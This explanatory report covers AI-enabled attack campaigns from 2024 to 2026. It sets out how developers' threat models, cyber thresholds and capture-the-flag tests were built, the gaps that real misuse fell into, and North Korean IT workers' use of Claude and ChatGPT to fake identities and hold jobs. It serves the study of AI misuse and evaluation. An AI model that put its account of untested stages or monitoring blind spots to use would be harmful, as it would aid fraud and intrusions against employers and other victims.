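# AI-Enabled Attack Campaigns That AI Developers' Threat Models Missed, 2024 to 2026

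## What a threat model is and how a case can fall outside it

An AI-enabled attack campaign is a crime or espionage operation in which people hand part of the work to an AI model, usually a large language model (a program that produces text and computer code) such as ChatGPT or Claude. The companies that build the most capable models try to foresee such uses before release by writing threat models, which describe who might do harm with a model and how. They then test whether the model is capable enough to make that harm possible. Between 2024 and 2026, criminals and state groups used language models in ways that these threat models had left out or discounted. The main cases are North Korean workers' use of false identities to get remote jobs, a data-extortion spree carried out with a coding agent, and an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, detected in September 2025.

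### From threat model to release

A threat model is a developer's written account of who could use a model to cause harm, what harm they could cause, and what steps they would take. Developers adapted threat modeling from computer security and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a threat model combines actors, attack pathways, the model abilities the attack depends on, and types of harm.

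In an invented example, a person with no training in hacking (the actor) buys a chatbot subscription (the means). The chatbot writes code that breaks into an old remote-access server at a water company, and the person uses that access to switch off the pumps (the steps). Two hundred thousand people lose their water for a week (the harm). A full threat model would have many pathways like this one.

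To make the story testable, the developer identifies the step that stops such people today, which here is writing the code. Many people might want to get into that server, but few can write the program that does it, so a model that writes it removes a bottleneck. The developer uses this to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own rules call for stronger safeguards. Here, a model would reach the threshold if it could get an untrained person through the break-in. A developer could base the threshold on something else, such as the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' policies and found that most cyber thresholds concern capability. It had already warned, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), that capability thresholds alone can miss how people will use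 a system after release.

The next step is to test the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes several test designs, including bottleneck assessments and threat simulations. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has the one skill that experts think is the obstacle to an attack. In the water company example, they would give the model a copy of the server software and see whether it can break in. In a threat simulation, testers play through a large part of the scenario, such as by building a mock water utility and attacking it from start to finish.

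Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied from May 14, 2025 until Version 3.0 replaced it on February 24, 2026, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), so it covers the cases of summer and autumn 2025. It required full testing when a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested model, meaning a fourfold rise in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques. Staff then had to argue that they had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, that the model lacked the skills these required, and that a realistic attacker with good tools could not draw out more capability. If they could not make this argument, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Staff also forecast how the results might change before the next round of testing.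 The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision based on the results.

OpenAI's procedure is broadly similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, and the company does not deploy a model above the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

Doubt therefore counts against release, but mostly when it concerns a written threat model. Anthropic's staff also had to argue that no untested threat model carried substantial risk, which is hard to argue well because the claim covers everything the team has not thought of. A developer can also monitor a capability without setting a threshold for it, as Anthropic then did with cyber operations, so no test result triggers action by itself.

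### Agents, scaffolds and hacking puzzles

A chatbot that answers questions gives an attacker limited help, since a person still has to carry out every step. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. For example, it runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. Agents act directly on other systems, so humans have fewer chances to step in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about accidents, and it applies equally to misuse. Agents can also work in groups. In the report's example, a lead agent splits a research question into parts and gives each part to a subagent.

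A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it chain tasks together. The same model can do much more in a good scaffold than in a chat window, so a test result always reflects both the model and the scaffold it was tested in.

Threat modelers divide an intrusion into stages, together called the attack lifecycle or "kill chain". An intruder gathers information about the target, gets in, moves from machine to machine through the network, and then steals or damages something. An AI model may be useful at one stage and useless at the next, which is why the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to look for bottlenecks along the whole chain.

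Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles in which a model must find and return a short text, the flag, hidden in a deliberately weak program or machine. The scores can overstate a model's ability if its training data included the published solution, or because the puzzle provides a clear goal that a real intruder would have to work out alone. They can also understate what attackers could do with the model if the attackers build a better scaffold than the testers did. The Forum adds that developers have no standard way of equipping models for these tests, so different companies' scores are hard to compare. Cyber ranges, which are whole mock networks, come closer to a real intrusion but may have no defenders.

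Even a fair benchmark score doesn't establish how useful a model would be in a real attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can analyze a flaw, then demonstrate it, then build a working exploit, distinguishes solving isolated tasks from being usable in a real attack. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) acknowledges that its scenarios cannot capture the full complexity of real misuse. Where nobody has studied uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it, the paper uses benchmark scores to estimate risk instead.

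### Safety frameworks and usage policies

A developer sets its thresholds and tests in its safety framework, the policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. It found that the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

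AI developers' safety frameworks are meant for catastrophes. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has no figure, but gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples of catastrophic risk. A gang that extorted half a million dollars from each of a hundred companies would take $50 million, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's dollar threshold.

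OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible and measurable as well as large. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause at that scale or cost with older tools, and it must be immediate or irreparable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) gives a similar list for the industry as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a framework of this kind covers only specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI defends the high bar as a way to give the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. That is a reasonable way to allocate scarce testing effort, but it does not answer Mowshowitz's objection about dangers that are never named.

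Ordinary crime falls under a different document, the usage policy, which sets the rules on what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* currently bans breaking into computer systems without permission, writing malware, extortion, phishing, scams, and faking identity or employment records, with no minimum amount of damage. A team at the company monitors use and can warn a customer, restrict the account or close it. The rules also follow observed misuse fairly closely. When the company added a section on attacks against computers and networks in 2025, its *Usage policy update* cited the abuses described in the company's first threat report, from March of that year.

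Developers apply the safety framework mainly before release, by testing the model, and the usage policy mainly after release, by monitoring customers. The two overlap, since Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework counted enforcement of the usage policy among the baseline safeguards for every model. But an act can violate the usage policy without appearing in the framework's threat models. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a task scam, comment spam and deceptive employment schemes. OpenAI disrupted these operations, but nothing in its framework would have required it to withhold a model because of them.

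### Three kinds of miss

A real case can fall outside a developer's threat model because the developer never listed the pathway, listed it but judged it beyond the current AI model's abilities, or listed it but judged the harm too small to trigger action. The water company example can illustrate each of these reasons.

Suppose that instead of attacking the server, the attacker has the model telephone the company's engineers in a supplier's voice until one of them gives up a password. If the developer had considered only break-ins through software, this is an unlisted pathway. No test covers it, so a low score on the server test doesn't show that the risk is low. The Frontier Model Forum expects such cases because attackers keep adapting AI tools in ways that the first round of threat modeling may not have anticipated, and it tells companies to update their threat models from incident reports.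 Outsiders should apply the "unlisted" label carefully, because companies publish summaries of their threat models, and a pathway missing from the summary may still be in the internal document.

Suppose instead that the developer did list the server, ran the test, and wrongly concluded that the model could not get in. Some months later, an attacker uses the model to get in. The attacker may have had a better scaffold or supplied the one skill the model lacked. This kind of miss is the easiest to demonstrate because readers can compare the published test results with the incident.

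In the last variant, the attacker ignores the pumps, locks the billing office's files and demands $50,000. The developer knew that the model could help with this but left it out of the release decision because the harm was too small. That may have been a sound judgment, since the developer could rely on its usage policy to deal with the attacker. It is harder to defend if four hundred people do the same thing in a month. The Forum lists as an open question whether to count uplift for each attacker or across a whole population of novices. A developer who counts it for each attacker can underestimate the total harm even after judging each case correctly.

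One campaign can involve more than one of these misses at different stages. Some successful attacks involve none. If the developer listed the pathway, took it seriously and built safeguards that an attacker then got around, the failure was in the safeguards rather than the threat model.

### Who can see misuse

Deciding which miss occurred requires knowing what the attacker used the model for, and no single party sees all of that.

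The company that runs the model sees the most of an operation because it has the account, the requests and the answers, but it loses sight of the operation when the output leaves its servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI phishing and scripting support* describes users who researched how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that one actor OpenAI had disrupted was the same one Anthropic had flagged, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* noted that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Each provider may therefore see only part of a campaign. It also chooses which parts to publish, and concern for its reputation may affect that choice.

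Providers cannot see some misuse, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model privately. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted that within a year attackers would be running their models locally, out of providers' sight. Providers were still finding and disclosing cases in 2026, so the prediction was at least too sweeping, though nobody can count the operations that did move to local models.

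Victims see the break-in, the missing data and the ransom note, so they can establish the damage, which the provider often cannot. But a phishing email does not show which model wrote it, and a stolen password works the same whoever typed it. Collections of victims' incidents have the same limitation. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* points out that Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches cites evidence of attackers' AI use "as reported by the AI platforms themselves."

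Police can seize a suspect's computer and demand records from a provider, so they may be able to connect the use of a model to an attack. But they usually arrive late, depend on someone reporting the crime, and have little reach into countries that shelter attackers. Outside researchers can analyze malware, examine servers that attackers left exposed, and test what a model can do. They cannot read a provider's logs, however, so they often have to trust its account of the model's role. Even together, these partial views do not give a reliable count of AI-enabled attacks. The law firm Hogan Lovells, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says it is difficult to confirm whether AI has increased the number of real-world cyber incidents.

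## What developers expected before mid-2025

Between December 2023 and May 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each defined which hacking abilities would make a model dangerous, and each judged that its current models fell short. Over the same period, the companies' investigators reported that attackers mostly used the models to do routine work faster. Whether a later case counts as a miss depends on what the companies had already written, including a few passages that came close to describing such cases.

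### Cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided cyber ability into four levels. A Low model helps attackers only with side work such as translation. A Medium model makes them much more productive, for example twice as fast, at central tasks such as turning a known flaw into an attack, moving through a network or staying undetected. Without human help, a High model can build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for well-defended systems, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. A Critical model can exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in any software, or invent and execute new attack strategies "given only a high level desired goal".

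OpenAI's rules allowed it to release any model that rated Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, including one that doubled a professional intruder's speed. OpenAI foresaw that state groups could use a Medium-rated model for ordinary techniques. Its rationale for that level mentions "low-level (potentially state) actors using known methods" and gives the example of Russian disinformation groups that rely on phishing and purchased tools.

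OpenAI put social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information, in a separate category, persuasion. It wrote that a model with Medium persuasive ability could affect social engineering much as hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce" would. OpenAI also considered that level acceptable for release. It said its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to monitor misuse for dangers it had left out.

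OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (April 2025) has only High and Critical levels. A model now reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The main worry at this level had shifted from rare, valuable exploits to a larger volume of existing kinds of attack.

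*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the new version, objected that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates cyber operations, and that a threshold based on automation could miss this. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for such cases, because it treats automation as only one way to remove a bottleneck. But the company described no other way, so its testers had no other written criterion. The essay expressed little concern about hacking with models that customers access through a developer's servers. It argued that small-scale misuse would probably happen first, people would notice it, and the developer could then withdraw the model.

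Version 2 also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, on the ground that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". Social engineering remained only in a research category called long-range autonomy, which covers models that deceive people while carrying out long attacks on their own. Neither the tracked risks nor this research category covered a person who used a chatbot to deceive an employer.

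OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models at the time, without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in cybersecurity. It expected this to change soon as models became more agentic. By December 2025, the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), after its models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months.

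Google DeepMind's thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels, were closer to ordinary crime. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, included two for cyberattacks. A model reached "cyber autonomy level 1" if it was capable of "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture". Google explained that people with little expertise could already carry out such attacks, but automation would make them much cheaper and possible at scale. A model reached "cyber enablement level 1" if it could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

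Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) no longer required a model to automate an attack fully to reach the autonomy level. It was enough that an attacker could use the model to "drastically reduce the cost" of a complete attack on a poorly secured organization. A footnote lists the theft of critical information as an example of such an attack. This comes close to describing the data-extortion spree of summer 2025, months before it happened. OpenAI's clause on automated operations required reasonably hardened targets, so a spree against weak ones might have counted under Google's framework but not under that clause.

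The other level was renamed "cyber uplift" and given a numerical threshold, which required a model to cut the overall cost of a high-impact attack by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. If an operation cost $1 million with those tools, a model would have to cut that to about $100,000 or less. A model that cut it to $300,000 would fall short, even though a spy agency could then run three operations for less than one had cost before.

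Google aimed to have the first version of the framework working by early 2025, which it thought would be "well before these risks materialize". In announcing the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". By Version 2.0, Google said it was unsure how well its levels tracked real-world harm. It had set them conservatively, so a model might reach one without much damage following.

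### "Cyber Operations" in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), from March, had formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a second list of abilities that the company monitored without a threshold. Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were finding chains of zero-days, developing complex malware and "orchestrating extensive hard-to-detect network intrusions". Version 2.2, from May, has the same entry word for word.

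The third example is a fair short description of the espionage campaign Anthropic detected four months later. The definition fits less well, because spies and data thieves usually copy information without destroying anything.

Anthropic said it had not set a threshold because it did not yet know where the threshold should lie or which safeguards it should trigger. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, since defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, the company planned to consult experts, consider restricting advanced cyber abilities to some customers, and test models "either pre- or post-deployment".

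The lack of a cyber threshold also weakened other parts of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty to map threat models applied "for each capability threshold", so the wording did not require it for hacking. Staff could also run the cyber tests after a model was on sale. Fraud fell under the usage policy, and Anthropic explained in a footnote to the Responsible Scaling Policy that it did not yet understand persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it.

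### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote cyber threat models and tested its AI models before release. The best record of this is its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. A system card is a developer's public account of a model and how the developer tested it. Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold at any level, so it used the names of its AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are tiers of required safeguards, to describe two degrees of danger.

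At "ASL-3", a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones do more at once. One of Anthropic's two scenarios was a modest increase in known kinds of attack that could cause an economic catastrophe. The increase might come from low-level groups using a model against poorly hardened targets, or from elite attackers running many operations in parallel, "possibly assisted by an expert-distilled harness". Such a harness is a scaffold with specialists' know-how built in, so that the model has less to work out.

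The other scenario was a surge of small attacks by unsophisticated criminals. Anthropic estimated that the average attack requiring cleanup costs a large company between $1 million and tens of millions of dollars, and that direct costs worldwide are between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. On those figures, a 10% rise in attacks of average size would cost at least another $10 billion a year. Anthropic thought the main barrier was that attackers could not yet automate or speed up such attacks enough.

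Much of what followed fits these scenarios. The low-level groups and weak targets resemble the data-extortion spree, and the harness and parallel operations resemble the espionage campaign. Anthropic had listed both pathways in general terms.

An "ASL-4" model could let a state with few resources operate like a top-tier government-backed hacking group, known in the industry as an advanced persistent threat (APT). Anthropic thought this would most likely come from expert or superhuman skill at the advanced stages of an operation, "such as novel vulnerability discovery and exploit development". It also said existing state programs might expand massively. A state group that used old tools but ran many agents at once would be hard to classify, because its scale would fit ASL-4 but would not come from the advanced skills Anthropic expected.

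To test for these abilities, Anthropic gave the models a code editor, a command line and standard security tools, and set them capture-the-flag challenges. It rated a challenge as easy if a person would need less than an hour and a half, medium if up to four hours, and hard if much longer. A model got credit if any one of 30 attempts succeeded. This is generous, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt would have about a 79% chance of getting credit. It's a sensible way to look for the upper limit of a model's ability, although Anthropic noted that success after many attempts may not help a novice much.

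| Challenges solved | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 12 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Cryptography | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Exploiting software on a remote server | 5 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Networks of several machines | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Cybench, a public benchmark (overlaps with the rows above) | 22 of 39 | 22 of 39 |

Opus 4 did well mainly on easy challenges. It solved all 11 easy web challenges but only one of the four harder ones. It also solved one easy and one medium network challenge, and Anthropic recorded the first unassisted success by any Claude model on a network challenge. The company then tried Opus 4 on three larger mock networks of 25 to 50 machines, using Incalmo, a harness from a collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University. Anthropic considered these the most realistic test of autonomous attacks but published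 no scores, reporting only that Opus 4 generally did better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain", and that it expected further improvement in future ones.

The scores alone do not establish this. Anthropic published pass marks for some other dangers but not for cyber, so a reader cannot tell which score would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic called the network challenges a key indicator of catastrophic risk and wrote that any success on them was significant, and Opus 4 solved half of them. It described the remote-server challenges as useful for ruling out danger, since a model without those skills could hardly help in an operation, and Opus 4 solved more than half of those. The conclusion could still be right, because most of the solved challenges were easy, but it was a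 judgment by experts. There were only four network challenges, so one more success would have raised the score from 50% to 75%.

The conclusion was also narrow, since Anthropic never claimed that Opus 4 was useless to criminals. Its own results suggested that the model could help them. Opus 4 did best on the web challenges, which Anthropic used to assess lesser harms such as ransomware. Anthropic thought that a model could meaningfully help attackers cause those harms even if it succeeded only some of the time.

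None of the listed cyber tests covers writing to victims, sorting stolen files or keeping up a false identity. None compares people working with the model to people working without it, although Anthropic ran such a trial for biological weapons. Anthropic did release Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, but it did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, and it focused them particularly on biology.

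### What attackers were doing with the models

The companies also had evidence from real user accounts. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft exposed five state-affiliated groups: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups looked up public information, translated documents, found errors in code and did basic programming. For example, the Chinese group Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, and the North Korean group Emerald Sleet identified defense experts and drafted text for possible use in phishing.

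OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI already offered. Earlier tests with outside experts had suggested the same. Microsoft similarly reported seeing "incremental early moves", in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Microsoft and OpenAI Issue a Stark Report* (2024).

Eleven months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample. Google found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using its Gemini assistant, with Iranian groups the heaviest users. The hackers used it at every stage of an attack, but mostly for research, debugging and translation. Chinese groups asked how to get deeper into networks they had already entered, and their requests resembled those of an IT administrator seeking help with a script.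 Google saw "productivity gains" but no new capabilities, and called AI "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It compared AI to the attack toolkits skilled attackers already had, and said AI also helped unskilled attackers learn faster.

Google could not have learned much about agents from its sample, however. The investigators studied the Gemini web application, where a person generally has to carry out the model's suggestions. They also looked only at groups they could already identify, which left out unknown groups and ordinary criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a second way to misuse AI, in which the attacker tells a model or agent to take the harmful action itself, such as finding and stealing sensitive data. But the overwhelming majority of what it saw was people using AI to speed up their own work. Attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards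 were crude and failed.

Google's report also describes an early case of the remote-worker fraud. North Korean users had asked Gemini to draft cover letters and research jobs, and Google judged that this probably supported the country's efforts to place clandestine IT workers in Western companies. Google listed this alongside the other routine uses. The safety frameworks of the time would not have led developers to test for it, since any chatbot can write a good cover letter.

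The most prominent case in Anthropic's first threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), is a commercial influence operation in which Claude ran more than 100 social media accounts. The customer had Claude write posts and decide when each account should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post. Anthropic called this semi-autonomous orchestration and expected more of it as agents improved.

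Another customer with little coding skill had progressed from simple scripts to a graphical program for producing malware that security software would not detect. Anthropic thought that people like this could now do work that used to require more expertise, which is more than a gain in productivity. A third customer posed as a hiring manager and had Claude polish messages to job seekers in Eastern Europe. This reversed the North Korean scheme, in which the applicant is the impostor.

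OpenAI and Google saw AI mainly as an aid to productivity, while Anthropic had started to observe it doing more. The evidence for the change was thin. Anthropic could confirm real-world activity only for the influence operation, which reached tens of thousands of genuine accounts without any post going viral. It had not confirmed that anyone had used the novice's malware or lost data to the false recruiter. Three weeks after publishing these cases, the company issued Version 2.2 of its policy with the cyber entry unchanged, which was consistent with its rules because none of the cases came close to a catastrophe.

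### What Google DeepMind thought the tests neglected

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to connect model testing with what attackers do. They analyzed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of conventional attacks, and chose seven common types: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and zero-day attacks. Experts then helped identify the bottlenecks in these attacks, and the team looked for tests of whether a model could reduce the resources needed at those stages.

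Rodriguez and colleagues reasoned that AI could do great damage without inventing new attacks. Few people can carry out an attack that requires months of expert work, but many more could if a model did most of that work. They therefore proposed tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks over time, as economists do with consumer prices.

They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The model often made small syntax errors that ruined a long sequence of steps, or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed. They concluded that current AI mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, in line with what Google's investigators had found in January.

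The model succeeded in 40% of challenges about avoiding detection and attribution and 30% of those about developing malware, but in only 6% of those about exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that most developers' tests measured. Rodriguez and colleagues argued that existing tests often overlooked evasion, persistence (keeping access after a break-in) and reconnaissance, where AI might help attackers considerably. Anthropic's list of tests for Opus 4, published two months later, includes reconnaissance in its network challenges but has no category for evading detection.

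Their case is stronger for evasion than for reconnaissance, where the model solved only 11% of challenges. For reconnaissance they relied more on how often real attackers asked for help with it. The scores probably understate what a determined attacker could get from this model, because each challenge allowed only 30 commands.

The team's own selection also had gaps. Its seven attack types do not include getting hired under a false name. The team's list of real instances of misuse does include searching large stores of data for sensitive documents and automating the theft of email from compromised accounts, both of which someone who steals data for ransom needs.

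### The assumptions

The later cases can be compared with the developer assumptions listed below. An assumption is "explicit" if a developer wrote it down and "inferred" if it follows from how developers set their thresholds or designed their tests.

1. Current models could not yet make severe cyber harm possible. Explicit: OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, and Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about catastrophic harm from Claude Opus 4 a month later.

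2. Attackers use models mainly to do familiar work faster. Explicit, as a description of 2023 and 2024, in the threat reports from OpenAI and Google Threat Intelligence Group. Neither promised that it would last, and Google expected attackers' methods to change as agents improved.

3. The gravest danger comes from new exploits or new kinds of attack. Explicit in OpenAI's Critical level, and in Anthropic's ASL-4 scenario as the most likely route.

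4. Commodity tools, even with a model to operate them, will not give an attacker the power of a top state group. Inferred from the previous assumption. OpenAI came nearest to writing it down in 2023, when it dismissed help with finding cheap, widely traded exploits as no real relief for attackers.

5. A person directs the operation until a model can run all of it. Inferred from OpenAI's emphasis on end-to-end automation. An attack in which agents do most of the work and a person approves a few decisions has no obvious place in that scheme. Google avoided the assumption in February 2025 by asking how much cheaper the attack became.

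6. Hacking puzzles and mock networks are a good guide to real danger. Explicit in Anthropic's choice of network challenges as key indicators. Rodriguez and colleagues disputed it in part, because the usual tests left out stages of an attack in which AI could help.

7. Fraud and hacking are separate problems. Inferred. Anthropic left fraud to its usage policy, and OpenAI filed social engineering under persuasion and then stopped tracking persuasion.

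8. Safeguards and account monitoring will stop misuse while it is still small. Inferred from the decision to leave lesser harms to these defenses. Google's finding that attempts to bypass Gemini's safeguards had failed supported it, at least for chat.

9. Developers have time to settle their cyber thresholds before the danger arrives. Explicit in Google's framework of 2024, and inferred from Anthropic's decision to postpone a threshold.

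10. Defenders may gain as much from AI as attackers do. Explicit, but only as a possibility. Anthropic gave it as a reason why stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, and Google as a reason to recommend only moderate protection against the theft of its models.

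## North Korean remote workers who relied on language models

The North Korean government places thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and keeps most of what they earn. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that some of these workers had used Claude to get hired and then to do their jobs. Most of their requests were for help that any programmer or job seeker might want. AI developers' cyber tests did not cover any of these requests.

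### The scheme before language models

The scheme was well established before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2025) cites a UN estimate that it has brought in $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018. In May 2022, the US government warned that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year, according to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026).

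North Korea traditionally trained these workers for years at institutions such as Kim Chaek University of Technology, as Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) recounts. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven countries that tracks violations of UN sanctions, divides what the workers do next into three phases. They build a false persona, apply for jobs, and then collect the pay and move it out of reach. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) summarizes the team's findings. (38 North is a website that analyzes North Korea, and DPRK stands for the country's official name.)

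The scheme also needs helpers abroad, as the Justice Department's case against Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey illustrates. From about 2021 to October 2024, the two and their partners used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get workers hired at more than 100 US companies. Helpers received the laptops that employers issued and kept hundreds of them running at home, in what investigators call laptop farms, so that the workers could control them from overseas while appearing to be in the United States. The two also set up shell companies that received millions of dollars from the employers and sent much of it to partners abroad.

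North Korea made more than $5 million from this one network, or roughly $50,000 per employer. The employers also spent at least $3 million on legal fees, network repairs and other costs. A federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months.

The size of the whole scheme is uncertain. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, puts the scheme's 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million. In an undated article, Fortune reports an FBI estimate of between hundreds of millions of dollars and $1 billion over five years. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the Treasury's total for 2024 alone would be most of the FBI's upper limit for five years.

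The sanctions monitors estimate that a worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month. At that rate, earning $800 million in a year would take about 6,700 to 19,000 workers. The state takes 85% to 90% of the revenue, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

### How the workers used Claude

Anthropic found many accounts by following up public reporting on the scheme and private leads from other organizations. It described four stages of the scheme, roughly the sequence the sanctions monitors used plus a stage for the job itself.

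In the first stage, the workers had Claude invent professional backgrounds, project histories and career stories, and explain cultural references that a person with such a background would know. One of Anthropic's examples, which uses mock-ups of the users' requests, includes a question about whether the University of Manchester teaches computer science and a résumé entry for a master's degree in software engineering from that university. Either text alone would be unremarkable, but a graduate would not need to ask the question.

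In the second stage, the workers used Claude to apply for jobs. It helped them tailor résumés to job descriptions, write cover letters and prepare for interviews. It also helped them during live coding tests, which employers use to check that an applicant can program.

Once hired, the workers used Claude to keep their jobs. They had it write and fix code, answer colleagues' comments on that code, and draft emails. Anthropic classed about 80% of the Claude use it saw as consistent with active employment. Two of the simulated prompts from this stage were "how to use outlook application?" and "what does mean this", the second followed by a colleague's cheerful message about a picnic. A newly hired immigrant could send both prompts for legitimate reasons.

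The last stage was sending the money home, which Anthropic listed as part of the operation without describing any use of Claude for it. The sanctions monitors found that workers moved their pay through payment companies, cryptocurrency and brokers. One broker the Treasury sanctioned, the head of a company in Vietnam, converted about $2.5 million, including IT workers' earnings, into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025.

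Anthropic also broke the activity down by type of work:

| Type of work | Share of activity | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Frontend development | 61% | Building the parts of websites and apps that users see |
| Programming and scripting | 26% | Python scripts and general coding tasks |
| Interview preparation | 10% | Mock interviews and practice answers |
| Backend development | 3% | Server software and the connections between systems |

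The three kinds of programming add up to 90%, more than the 80% that Anthropic linked to active employment. Some of the code may have been for portfolios or hiring tests, but Anthropic did not explain the difference or say whether the percentages count requests, conversations or accounts. The table probably leaves out some of what the workers did, because it has no row for résumés or messages to colleagues, both of which Anthropic described as important. The table is still good evidence that most of the use was routine programming.

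### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) had described much the same behavior six months earlier. The accounts' methods matched those that Microsoft and Google had already attributed to an IT-worker scheme with possible links to North Korea. OpenAI could not determine the users' locations or nationalities, so its attribution depends on this resemblance.

The users had ChatGPT invent the applicants, as well as other people who could refer them for jobs and answer reference checks. They wrote social media posts to recruit real people who would host laptops or lend their identities for background checks. After apparently getting hired, they used ChatGPT for coding and for messages to coworkers. They also asked it for excuses to give when an employer noticed that they avoided video calls, worked strange hours or logged in from the wrong country.

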